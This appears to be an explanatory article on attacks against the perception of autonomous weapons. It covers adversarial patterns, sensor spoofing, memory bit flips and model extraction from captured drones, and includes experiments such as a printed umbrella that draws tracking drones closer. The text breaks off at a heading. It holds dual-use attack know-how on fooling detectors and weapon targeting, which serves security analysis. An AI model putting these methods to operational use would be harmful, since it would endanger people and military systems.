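# Remote and hardware-access attacks on the perception of autonomous weapons

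## How an autonomous weapon perceives, and what access means

An autonomous weapons system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Sensors such as cameras, thermal imagers, radars and satellite-navigation receivers supply data, which onboard software turns into a list of objects, each with a type and a position. This chain from sensor to processor is the weapon's perception. The weapon relies on this perception after activation, so anyone who can falsify the measurements or the processing can change what it attacks or prevent it from attacking at all.

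Attacks on an autonomous weapon's perception differ most in what the attacker has to touch. In a remote attack, the attacker doesn't touch the weapon but works through the scene in front of it, signals sent to its sensors, or a network. In a hardware-access attack, the attacker must physically handle the device that carries the processor, whether in the factory, in storage, during maintenance or after capture. Armies need to know the difference to decide what to guard. It also matters to investigators, who must work out after a strike on the wrong object which kind of attack occurred, or whether the software simply made a mistake.

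Autonomous weapons are older than modern machine learning. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, entered service in 1980 and performs every step from search to firing without operator input. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that weapons of this kind have so far mostly fired at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Image recognition widens the list of possible targets to vehicles and people on the ground, where mistakes are easier to make and easier for an attacker to cause.

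### What counts as autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Lawyers often cite two similar ones, from the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The American definition, in Directive 3000.09, covers a weapon that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Red Cross definition likewise covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Both depend on the word "select", but Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves.

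People do part of the work of selecting targets when they fix in advance a description of what the weapon may hit. *Target profiles* (2020), by the disarmament group Article 36, calls this description a target profile, meaning the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. The weapon then looks for things that fit. Human and machine share the task of selection if "selecting" includes choosing the category of target, but selection is fully automatic if the word means only finding an instance of that category. Sari sees selection as narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, so the useful question about any weapon is who carries out which stage.

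A United Nations expert group came nearest to a common text. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating it. In a United Nations transcript from that day, the group's chair explained that whether a system fits this characterisation depends on what it can do, regardless of the purpose for which engineers designed it. The chair also explained that "select" depends on whether the planners or the weapon choose the specific targets. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, that is a "specific group of targets", and a weapon sent against it is, by implication, outside the characterisation.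 If they have named only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members to engage, the weapon is inside it.

That is not yet a legal definition. The chair called it a working characterisation, and Turkey stated for the record that it regards the text as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. Another transcript, from the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows how far apart the parties remain. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, while Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. In November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,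 as saying that a binding treaty is still possible.

Ukraine has no formal definition of "autonomous systems". According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, its military uses the term interchangeably with "unmanned systems", including for platforms whose only automatic functions are basic navigation or targeting. A report of an "autonomous" drone in Ukraine may therefore describe one with much less autonomy than a weapon that picks its own target.

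The target profile is the part that matters for perception. A commander may choose the category with great care, but whether an object on the ground counts as a member depends on the sensors and the software.

### From camera frame to steering command

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, describes one such chain from end to end. A drone flew at Karlskoga in Sweden, at −18 °C and in heavy fog, looking for three kinds of military vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The drone did all the computing on board.

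A camera's lens focuses light on a chip whose cells collect electric charge. A converter turns each charge into a number, and further circuits adjust brightness and colour. The software receives an array with three numbers for every pixel, or about 1.2 million numbers for a frame of 640 by 640 pixels, the standard input size for the type of detector in Scaleout's drone. These numbers are all the software receives from that camera, so it will treat two different scenes the same way if they produce the same numbers.

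The next stage is the detector. Scaleout used YOLOv8 Nano, a neural network with roughly three million adjustable weights, on a small Nvidia computer board. Developers train such a network on labelled pictures, adjusting the weights until its output agrees with the labels. In flight, the network outputs a box at each of several thousand positions in the frame, with a score for every class it was trained on. Software then discards the low-scoring boxes and keeps only the best one where several cover the same object. Each remaining detection consists of a class, a box, a confidence score and a time. The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes. It is not the probability that the label is right, and it can be high even for an object unlike anything in the training pictures.

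Speed limits how much checking is possible. The drone flew at about 20 metres per second and its camera took 30 frames per second, so the drone moved about two thirds of a metre between frames. Scaleout limited processing to 30 milliseconds per frame because the error in a target's estimated position grows with speed and delay.

A box in an image is not yet a place on the ground. Scaleout's drone has no depth sensor, and it works out distance from the apparent size of the object, using the geometry of a pinhole camera:

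distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

with the focal length and the image height both in pixels. Suppose a vehicle is 3 metres tall, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the box is 30 pixels high. The distance is then 100 metres. If the box is one pixel too tall, the answer drops to about 97 metres. The real height, though, comes from a stored table of object sizes, and the software looks it up by class. A wrong label therefore does double damage: it misnames the object, and it can also put the object in the wrong place. Had the software taken the vehicle for a type 4 metres tall, it would have placed it at 133 metres.

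The drone must also know its own position and which way its camera points. The maker's account opens with a drone that flies without "GPS-assisted handholding", but later lists GPS drift among the causes of position error. Satellite navigation evidently enters the calculation somewhere, which means an attacker could try to deceive a second sensor.

The tracker links detections over time. In many systems it predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame, matches new boxes to the predictions and drops an object after too many misses. Scaleout's tracker also filters its position estimates through a gate and keeps a running average of each target's position, giving more weight to confident detections. A detection with a score of 0.9 might count three times as much as one with 0.3. Single frames gave errors of between 0.5 and 5 per cent, and the combined estimate settled to within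 one or two metres of the true position. Averaging reduces random errors but does not reduce an error that is the same in every frame, which is the kind a deliberate attacker would want to cause.

Target choice, the step that diplomats argue about, is a small part of the software. A weighted formula scores every detected object by criteria that people set for the mission, and the object with the highest score becomes the target. The software keeps ranking objects throughout the flight, and if one with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval.

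A controller steers the drone by correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second, based on how far off target it is, how long the error has lasted and how quickly the error is changing. If the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to the target's last stored position and keeps looking. It resumes pursuit once the detector reports the target again above a confidence threshold. This memory makes the drone robust against fog and dropped detections, but it also means that a false detection can keep guiding the drone for a while after it has vanished from the image.

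Sari adds that autonomous weapons in general carry far less processing capacity than a headquarters has. A headquarters can compare a doubtful image with other intelligence, but a small drone without a radio link has only its own sensors, its stored data and whatever its makers and operators loaded before launch.

### Two demonstrations and the decisions people made in them

In January 2026, Scaleout's software guided a live strike in Sweden by a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. The drone came from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors and was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, it searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it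 and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication. The article treats the strike and the flight at −18 °C as separate events, so the speeds and errors given above may not apply to the strike.

People made more of the decisions than the headlines suggested. They set the mission parameters, which called for an armoured engineering vehicle, and someone pressed a button to start the mission. A pilot stood by to take over. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that humans had drawn. The drone found the objects, labelled them, ranked them and went to the top-ranked one. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes the ranking as onboard logic that weighs mission requirements against data from the surroundings. This would seem to count as autonomous on the UN chair's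 reading, since the drone chose a specific target within the category people had supplied. The standby pilot does not change what the system can do. ALMA has not led to a NATO order or to use in combat.

The American company Scout AI has shown a different design. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, reports on a closed test in central California in which a person typed a command phrase into the company's software, Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters drew up a plan and passed parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on the drones it carried. The smaller models gave orders to the software that drives and flies the machines. Without human intervention, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck.

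The human decision here lay mostly in the command phrase and in the rules of engagement that Scout AI's chief technology officer says constrain the software. Jacobs does not give the wording of the phrase, but whether the system meets the definition depends on it. If the order is to destroy one particular truck, the machine only has to find it, whereas an order to destroy any truck in an area lets the machine choose the target.

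The two designs also differ in what an attacker can target. Scaleout's detector returns bounding boxes for a short list of object classes. A large model that plans from written instructions has more inputs and more steps at which it can go wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, doubts how well anyone can verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI expected its system to need at least another year before it was ready for deployment.

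### Where the attacker touches the system

An attacker can enter the chain at four places. A scene attack changes what is in front of the sensor, with camouflage, a decoy or a printed pattern. A signal attack sends light, radio waves or sound to the sensor, either to make it accept a false signal as real (spoofing) or to drown out the true one (jamming). A network attack comes through a data link, a software update or the model's training data. These three are remote. In a hardware attack, an attacker who has the device in hand enters through the processor, its memory or the surrounding circuits.

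An autonomous weapon that flies without a radio link can still be attacked through a network, because it may have received its recognition model over one before takeoff. Scaleout's drones exchange detections with each other and with the ground station whenever a link is available, and the company's software can push new recognition models to single drones or entire swarms without manual work. Ground stations also train models on data from their own units and share the resulting changes, so what one battalion has seen improves the detectors of all the others, which is useful against new camouflage.

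The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a computer security standard maintained by the international association FIRST, rates how serious a software flaw is, partly by the access an attacker needs. It grades that access under "attack vector". "Network" means the attacker can be anywhere that network traffic can come from. "Adjacent" means on the same local network or within range of a short-distance link such as Bluetooth. "Local" usually means the attacker can already run programs on the device or log in to it. "Physical" means the attacker has to touch or manipulate the device. Version 3.1 gives these grades weights of 0.85, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.20, which are multiplied with other factors to score how easy the flaw is to exploit. All else being equal, a flaw that requires touch gets less than a quarter of the exploitation score of one that an attacker can reach over the internet. Version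 4.0 calculates scores differently but keeps the four grades.

The CVSS scale only partly fits attacks on weapons. Network attacks count as "network" or "adjacent", sometimes "local", and an attack with the processor in hand is "physical". Scene and signal attacks fit badly. Someone who spreads a printed sheet over a truck needs no network connection or login, because the camera records the pattern with the rest of the scene. "Adjacent" is perhaps the nearest grade, since the attacker must usually get something close to the weapon or into its line of sight, but that grade was designed for network protocols. The scale also doesn't measure how hard it is to get near a weapon in a war. When a drone crashes behind enemy lines, for example, the enemy can get "physical" access with little effort.

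In CVSS, a "physical" attack requires contact with the hardware, but in machine learning the term typically means an attack that uses a real object, such as a printed pattern that a camera photographs. Such a pattern requires no contact with the hardware. In a "digital" attack, the researcher edits the pixels of an image file. This would be difficult to repeat against a real drone, because the attacker would need a way into the computer somewhere between the camera and the detector.

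### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it, although papers often conflate the two. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including its weights, and can calculate how each small change to an image would change the model's scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe how the system behaves, for instance by presenting images and noting the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its weights. The term "hidden-box" is used less consistently. Some writers use it to mean black-box, but it can also mean the harder case in which the attacker cannot query the system and has to practise on a substitute.

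An attacker at any point of entry may have any degree of knowledge about the model. A printed pattern is a scene attack whether its maker calculated it from the weapon's own weights or guessed. A technician with the device on a bench may know nothing about the model and can still cause errors by disturbing the processor. Researchers have reason to begin with white-box experiments, which show the worst that an attack could do, but a high success rate in them is little evidence of what an opponent who has never seen the model could achieve. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its SABER programme to assess military AI under attack in conditions closer to real operations.

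Manufacturers disclose some of this knowledge themselves. Scaleout has publicly named its detector family and computer board, which gives outsiders gray-box knowledge, though far less than the trained weights would. An attacker who captures one drone with poorly protected memory may be able to extract the model that every other drone of that type carries. If the memory is encrypted, the attacker may still try a side-channel attack, which uses physical traces of the computation, such as power use or radio emissions, to recover secret data. Hardware access to a single drone can therefore provide white-box knowledge for remote attacks on the whole fleet, until the owner changes the model.

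### Cases that cross the line

Some attacks begin with hardware access and take effect remotely, or the reverse. For example, altering a chip before delivery requires access to the hardware, or at least to its production, but it may happen years before the weapon flies and thousands of kilometres away. The trigger could then arrive through a sensor or over the radio, with nobody near the weapon when it fails. The attack would look remote to an observer in the field, but it counts as a hardware-access attack because the trigger would have no effect without the earlier tampering. If the intruder instead changed the design files on the manufacturer's computers, the entry point was a network, and no one outside the production line ever touched the chip.

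Software can also trigger faults in memory hardware. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows packed close together. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program that repeatedly activates the same rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until bits there flip, an effect now known as Rowhammer. This corrupts physical memory much as fault injection with laboratory equipment would, but the attacker only needs to run a program on the machine. In CVSS terms the attack is "local", though it may be "network" if the program can arrive over a link.

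In both cases the corrupted part is hardware, so the classification depends on what contact the attacker needed at some point in the weapon's life. An investigator who finds a flipped bit in a recovered memory chip therefore still has to determine whether somebody handled the device, somebody sent it a program, or the bit flipped by accident, as occasionally happens.

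## What theory says each kind of access can change

One line of notation covers every way into an autonomous weapon's perception:

output = f(S(x); w)

Here x is the scene in front of the weapon, S is the sensor that turns the scene into numbers, f is the program that processes those numbers, and w is the set of stored weights that f uses. The output is a list of objects. In Scaleout's drone, x might be a foggy field with a radar vehicle in it, S the camera, f the detection and tracking software, and w the detector's weights.

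| Attack | What the attacker changes | What still works as built |
|---|---|---|
| Scene attack | x | sensor, program and weights |
| Signal attack | S(x), the measurement | program and weights |
| Network attack | the data that reach f, or f or w | usually the sensor |
| Hardware-access attack | S(x), f, w or the output itself | possibly nothing |

A scene attack does not alter the weapon itself. The camera records real light and the program processes the pixels as usual, so a check that the software is genuine, such as a digital signature, will pass. The same check can catch someone who alters w on the device, unless that person has also compromised the check. It cannot catch an attacker who corrupted the training data, because the manufacturer unknowingly signs the bad weights. An attacker who can write to the output can replace one label with another without any knowledge of image recognition.

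Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy*, classify attacks on autonomous systems by where they start and where they take effect. In a "physical-cyber" attack, the attacker disturbs a physical part, such as a sensor, so that the software receives false data. In a "cyber-physical" attack, the attacker uses a software weakness to influence the machine's physical behaviour. They consider both kinds harder to diagnose than purely physical or purely cyber attacks, and note that existing defences generally cover only the physical side or only the cyber side.

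A signal attacker controls S(x) less fully than the notation suggests. *Sensor Security* (2022) traces the basic weakness to the lack of encryption in light, sound and radio echoes, so a sensor converts a false signal as readily as a true one. But injecting a false signal is easier than choosing what the sensor will report. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) models an attacker who chooses only the transmitted signal, up to a maximum strength, and cannot control the true signal, the background noise or the response of the circuits.

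The model has three degrees of attacker success. An "existential" injection pushes the reading further from the truth than rounding and ordinary noise would explain, but the attacker cannot steer it. A "selective" injection produces one particular false reading, and a "universal" injection produces any reading the attacker chooses. Disturbing the reading may be enough to blind a weapon, but making it report a vehicle that isn't there takes something closer to a selective injection. An attacker at twice the distance needs four times the transmitting power. Giechaskiel and colleagues tried their definitions on a smartphone microphone and on converter chips, so the model provides a way to measure the danger to a weapon's sensors but no estimate of how large it is.

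### How an attacker computes a pattern

Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. An attacker computes an adversarial pattern by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image instead. The gradient of the loss shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel moves the output closer to the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and a computer changes the pixels accordingly in many small steps.

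A pattern made this way fits a single image. Once somebody prints it and a camera photographs it from a different angle or in different light, nearly every pixel value changes and the effect often disappears. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem with a method they named expectation over transformation. It looks for the pattern p that does best on average:

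minimise over p: average over t in T of L(f(t(p); w), y)

Here t is one possible camera view of the pattern, with a given angle, distance and lighting. T is the range of views the attacker expects, y is the desired wrong output, and L is the loss. At each step the computer draws a few views at random and adjusts the pattern to work better in them. The original version also penalises visible differences from the unaltered object. That restriction matters less to someone who is covering a truck and doesn't mind if the sheet looks odd.

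Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface computed in this way and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. For a baseball, the target label was espresso, and the classifier gave that label in 59 of 100 photographs. Both attacks were white-box, meaning the team could compute the classifier's gradients.

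The method gives no guarantee for views outside T, and covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. This seriously limits the method against a weapon that approaches from far away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sheet one metre wide spans 100 pixels at 10 metres but only about three at 300 metres, too few to show any fine pattern. The weapon may have picked its target before the pattern becomes visible.

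### Why patterns transfer only in part

An attacker who doesn't have the weapon's weights can compute a pattern on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define transferability as the loss that the target model incurs on an input made for the surrogate. For small changes to an image, they derive what amounts to a simple product:

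increase in the target's loss = ε × g × cos θ

where ε is the size of the permitted change, g is the size of the target's gradient (how strongly its loss reacts to changes in the pixels) and θ is the angle between the gradients of surrogate and target. If surrogate and target are the same model, θ is zero, the cosine is 1 and the attacker gets the full white-box effect. At 60 degrees the effect is half as large. At 90 degrees nothing transfers, however well the pattern works on the surrogate. The product is only an approximation for a printed sheet, which replaces whole regions of the image, but it does show what the attacker is missing.

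*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) similarly divides the problem into how well an attack works on the surrogate and how much of that effect is lost on the target. Patterns tend to overfit the surrogate, so further optimisation can improve results there without improving them on the weapon.

Two random directions in a space with a million dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so if an attack transfers between separately trained models, the models must have something in common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to details in the images that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Different models learn to rely on the same details. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose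 a mechanism inside the network. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and changing one also changes others. In small artificial networks, they varied how strongly the input data constrained how the concepts were arranged. Only 5 per cent of attacks transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated and each training run produced its own arrangement. This rose to 33 per cent when inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 98 per cent when correlations across all the classes forced nearly the same arrangement every time.

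If this carries over to military detectors, two armies that train on pictures of the same vehicles could have similar weaknesses without sharing any code. Results on ordinary image networks are mixed. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), patterns computed on a normally trained model tend to work mainly on that model, but they can transfer strongly between closely related models, such as a small and a large version of the same design.

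Common tests also overstate how well attacks transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often let each pixel change by 16 of 255 brightness levels and count any wrong answer as a success. That much distortion can make many models fail even if they share no weakness. When the team allowed only four levels and required one particular wrong answer, most attacks had a transfer rate near zero. But attacks did transfer between models hardened by similar methods. With the same four-level limit, but with any wrong answer counted, patterns computed against one filter that cleans images before recognition got past other such filters 80.4 per cent of the time on average. An army that hardens all its detectors in the same way may therefore make them easier to defeat at once, even though each one is stronger.

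An attacker can sometimes predict how often patterns will fool an unseen model, but it is much harder to predict whether a specific pattern will. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, predicted transfer success rates with over 90 per cent accuracy for some types of attack, though the results varied between subsets of their data. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether one specific pattern will fool an unseen model. An attacker with one truck to hide needs to know whether a particular pattern will work, which a success rate across many patterns does not show.

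Printing further weakens the transfer of patches between models. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), patches that transferred well to some models as image files performed so poorly in front of real cameras that the paper omits the numbers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), however, reports patches that transferred in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

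### A box that is too small

An attack on perception can distort the estimated distance to an object without making the object vanish or changing its label. For example, a drone follows a person 1.8 metres tall at a distance of 10 metres, using a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The person's height in the image is 1,000 × 1.8 ÷ 10 = 180 pixels. If an attack makes the reported box 20 per cent too short in every frame, the box measures 144 pixels, and the pinhole formula gives a distance of 1,000 × 1.8 ÷ 144 = 12.5 metres.

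The drone flies forward to restore its set distance. It stops when the reported box is 180 pixels high again, which requires a true image height of 180 ÷ 0.8 = 225 pixels. The person fills 225 pixels at 1,000 × 1.8 ÷ 225 = 8 metres. The drone's own reading is then exactly 10 metres, so nothing in its log looks wrong.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this result. The final distance equals the starting distance multiplied by the factor by which the box shrinks and by the ratio of the pattern-carrying object's size to the person's. With equal sizes, a factor of 0.8 and a starting distance of 10 metres, the final distance is again 8 metres. The factor applies to lengths, so if the box loses 20 per cent of its area, its height falls by only about 11 per cent and the drone stops at roughly 8.9 metres.

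A constant error doesn't accumulate, so the drone in the example stays at 8 metres. To draw it closer, an attacker has to make the box shrink further as the drone approaches, which is why Xie and colleagues computed the pattern on their printed umbrella for a series of decreasing distances.

A drone built to strike closes in on its target rather than holding its distance. With the same error, it would place a target 100 metres away at 125 metres. The error shrinks in proportion as the drone approaches, so it matters most if the drone loses sight of the target early and has to fly to a stored position.

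### A bit that flips

Someone who can reach the memory can change a weight directly, and the damage depends on how the computer stores it. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for the fraction. A weight of 0.5 is 2^−1, and the standard adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits contain 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, they become 11111110, or 254. The exponent is then 254 − 127 = 127, and the weight changes from 0.5 to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead would change the weight by only about 0.00000006.

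Flipping the top exponent bit of nearly any weight between −1 and 1 multiplies it by the same enormous factor. The program multiplies weights by other numbers and adds up the products, so the product from one such weight can be far larger than all the others combined. The detector may then give the same useless answer for every image, or the calculation may overflow. Either failure disables the weapon but is conspicuous, and a simple check for weights outside the normal range would find the altered weight.

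Small computers often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. The number 5 is stored as 00000101, and the leftmost bit, which carries the sign, counts as −128. If that bit flips, the value becomes −128 + 5 = −123. The program multiplies the integer by a scale factor, such as 0.01, so the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. No single flip can move an 8-bit weight by more than 128 steps, so the damage is smaller than with 32-bit numbers, but it is harder to notice because −123 is a valid value. One such change among three million weights may have no visible effect, and experiments are needed to find out how many well-chosen flips a real network can withstand.

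An altered weight stays in use for every later image until someone reloads the model, while a printed pattern affects only the frames in which it appears.

### What access costs, and what one captured weapon is worth

An attacker usually has to gain hardware access to each weapon separately. To alter the memory of 500 drones, somebody has to get hold of all 500 and return them without the owner noticing. The effort needed for a scene attack depends instead on the number of objects to protect, because the attacker computes the pattern once and then needs one sheet for each object. If all the drones run the same model, protecting forty trucks takes forty sheets, whether the enemy has five drones or 500.

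The cost of a signal attack grows with the area and time it covers, because a transmitter has to be in range and switched on when the weapon arrives. A network attacker may reach a whole fleet for the cost of one intrusion if a false update passes for a real one. Hardware access can cost as little per weapon if the attacker gets into the production line and alters a part that every unit shares, though getting in may be very hard.

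An attacker who captures one weapon and extracts its weights no longer needs a surrogate for any weapon that carries the same weights. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, the angle θ is zero for all of these weapons. The captured weapon also contains the real sensor and program, so the attacker can test printed patterns in front of the actual camera and measure the range of views T instead of guessing it. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can learn as much about a consumer drone by buying one of the same model and reverse-engineering it.

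Even if encryption keeps the weights secret, the captor can show the unit as many images as needed and record its outputs without the other side knowing, which is far more than an opponent in the field can do.

Retraining the model on the remaining weapons helps, but an old pattern may keep some of its effect if the updated model starts from the captured model's weights. *Defense That Attacks* suggests this because it found strong transfer between closely related models. Loading different models on different drones helps only if the models fail in different ways. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that if a system switches at random between defences that share a weakness, one pattern can defeat them all.

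### When a second sensor helps

Suppose an attack fools a weapon's camera in 30 per cent of cases and its thermal imager in 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of cases. If a single cause produces both failures, the figure can be as high as 20 per cent, at which point the camera adds no protection beyond what the thermal imager gives.

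The rule for combining the sensors also matters. A weapon that engages only when both report a target is hard to provoke with a decoy, which would succeed in 6 per cent of cases. But it is easy to hide from, because fooling either sensor is enough, which happens in 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent of cases. If a report from either sensor can trigger an attack, a decoy would succeed in 44 per cent of cases and hiding in 6 per cent. A designer who mainly wants to avoid striking the wrong object would require both sensors to agree and accept that camouflage becomes easier.

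Sensors that work on different physical principles are not automatically independent. A full-size decoy tank with a heater inside has the right shape for the camera and the right temperature for the thermal imager. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, describes an object designed to go undetected by both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also describes attacks that falsify only one sensor but succeed because the software gives that sensor the most weight at that moment. If a vehicle uses satellite navigation to correct its lidar scans for its own movement, a false position also distorts the lidar picture.

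Zhang and colleagues nevertheless regard fusion, the combination of several sensors, as a major obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. An object missing from the lidar data may still show up on camera. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their survey, researchers had evaluated only four against fused sensors. The success rates for the other 55 could greatly overstate how well they would work against a weapon with several sensors. The rates would be less misleading for a drone like Scaleout's, which finds and measures its targets with a camera alone.

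Sensor fusion does not protect against an attack later in the processing chain. If a single processor combines the readings from two sensors, an attacker who alters that processor's memory or output can falsify the result even if both sensors are working correctly.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one frame, but a weapon moves in response to its perception system's output, and that movement changes the next scene. Zhang and colleagues stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee physical harm, because trackers and controllers absorb brief errors. If frames were independent, an attack that works in 90 per cent of them would work in six in a row only 53 per cent of the time. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so failures cluster and the true figure could be higher. A tracker can also keep following a false object through frames where the attack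 fails. The combined result of these effects cannot be calculated from single images.

The formula also does not model an opponent who learns. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the contest as a game in which neither side can see the other's state directly, and the defender looks for the strategy that gives the best chance of completing the mission against the worst attack. An exact solution would require unlimited memory, so they limit both sides to strategies with finite memory. Their paper describes the method and a planned experiment with three robots but reports no results.

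Some weapons have inputs that the formula doesn't show, such as the typed command in Scout AI's test. Zhang and colleagues' survey excludes systems built on large general-purpose models, and most of the theory above concerns models that classify images or detect objects in them.

The formula is also of little use for working out what caused an error. A detector may miss a vehicle because of a printed pattern, a false signal or an altered weight, or because it never learned to recognise that vehicle in fog. All four can produce the same empty list of detections. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the recorded sensor data and a copy of the program and weights that were running at the time.

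## Experiments with objects placed in view

Experiments can test what the one-frame formula leaves out, such as whether a pattern still works after printing, at a distance or while the drone is moving. The studies below used consumer drones, research drones, robot cars and recorded images rather than weapons, so applying their results to weapons requires care. They also differ in realism. Digital tests use edited copies of stored images and printed tests use footage of real objects, but the software's output doesn't move anything in either type. In a closed-loop test, the output steers a machine, which changes the next image. Commercial products are usually the hardest to attack because the researchers don't know the software.

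### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Xie and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, presented their umbrella attack at the NDSS security conference in 2026. It exploits the function that lets a camera drone follow a person. The user marks the person in one frame, which the software keeps as a template. In each later frame, a neural network called a single-object tracker searches near the last known position for the best match to the template and draws a box around it. If the person opens the printed umbrella towards the drone, the tracker can lock on to a small part of the pattern. The box then shrinks and the drone flies closer, as in the earlier example of a box that is too small.

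The team first ran digital tests, using software to place the umbrella in aerial videos. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's confidence was high and its box was small and lay entirely within the umbrella. Averaged over strict and lenient thresholds, the patterns succeeded in 53.6 per cent of frames, compared with 36.0 per cent for an umbrella with a photograph of the followed person on it. The patterns did no worse in places missing from the training videos (61.8 per cent), but success fell to 34.0 per cent when both the place and the person were new.

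For the closed-loop trials, the researchers built a drone with tracking models they knew in full. For safety reasons, somebody carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the reported box was back to its original size, roughly where a flying drone would have stopped. The trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Against two of the tracking models, umbrella patterns computed for a series of decreasing distances brought the drone to within half a metre every time, close enough to hit it. Patterns computed without that series never brought the drone that close.

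The paper also reports success rates of 85.7 to 100 per cent for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, and within 6 metres, the range of a known attack with projected light. These figures are weaker evidence, because some trials started at or inside those distances. Seven successes in seven trials could also occur with a lower true rate. If the true rate were 65 per cent, this would happen about one time in twenty.

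The team did fly the commercial drones, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so covering the body does not explain the result. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the tracker's state. Ten flights are too few to rank the drones reliably, since the Mini 4 Pro could have a true crash rate of about 26 per cent and still record no crashes.

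Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it had not brought the research drone within half a metre as some others had. Its pattern contains a shape like a standing person. The team also tried patterns on tracking models other than the one they were made for. Patterns computed for decreasing distances succeeded in 4.0 per cent of frames on average, compared with 13.1 per cent for patterns computed without those distances. The pattern that fooled the commercial drones succeeded in 18.2 per cent. An attacker therefore has to choose between drawing a known drone all the way in and having some effect on an unknown one.

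The umbrellas worked at up to 20 metres, and sometimes at 30 or 40. Consumer drones of this kind follow a person from at most about 20 metres. A reconnaissance drone that keeps a set distance could be vulnerable in the same way. But a diving munition whose tracker locked on to part of the umbrella would still be heading for the person underneath.

The researchers surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out whether the umbrella would attract attention. Participants watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day, and 116 of them didn't notice the umbrella. When participants saw the printed umbrella beside eight ordinary ones, ten picked it as the most suspicious. The survey measures what passers-by notice, which is a poor guide to what trained observers would notice.

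### Consistency checks and range measurement

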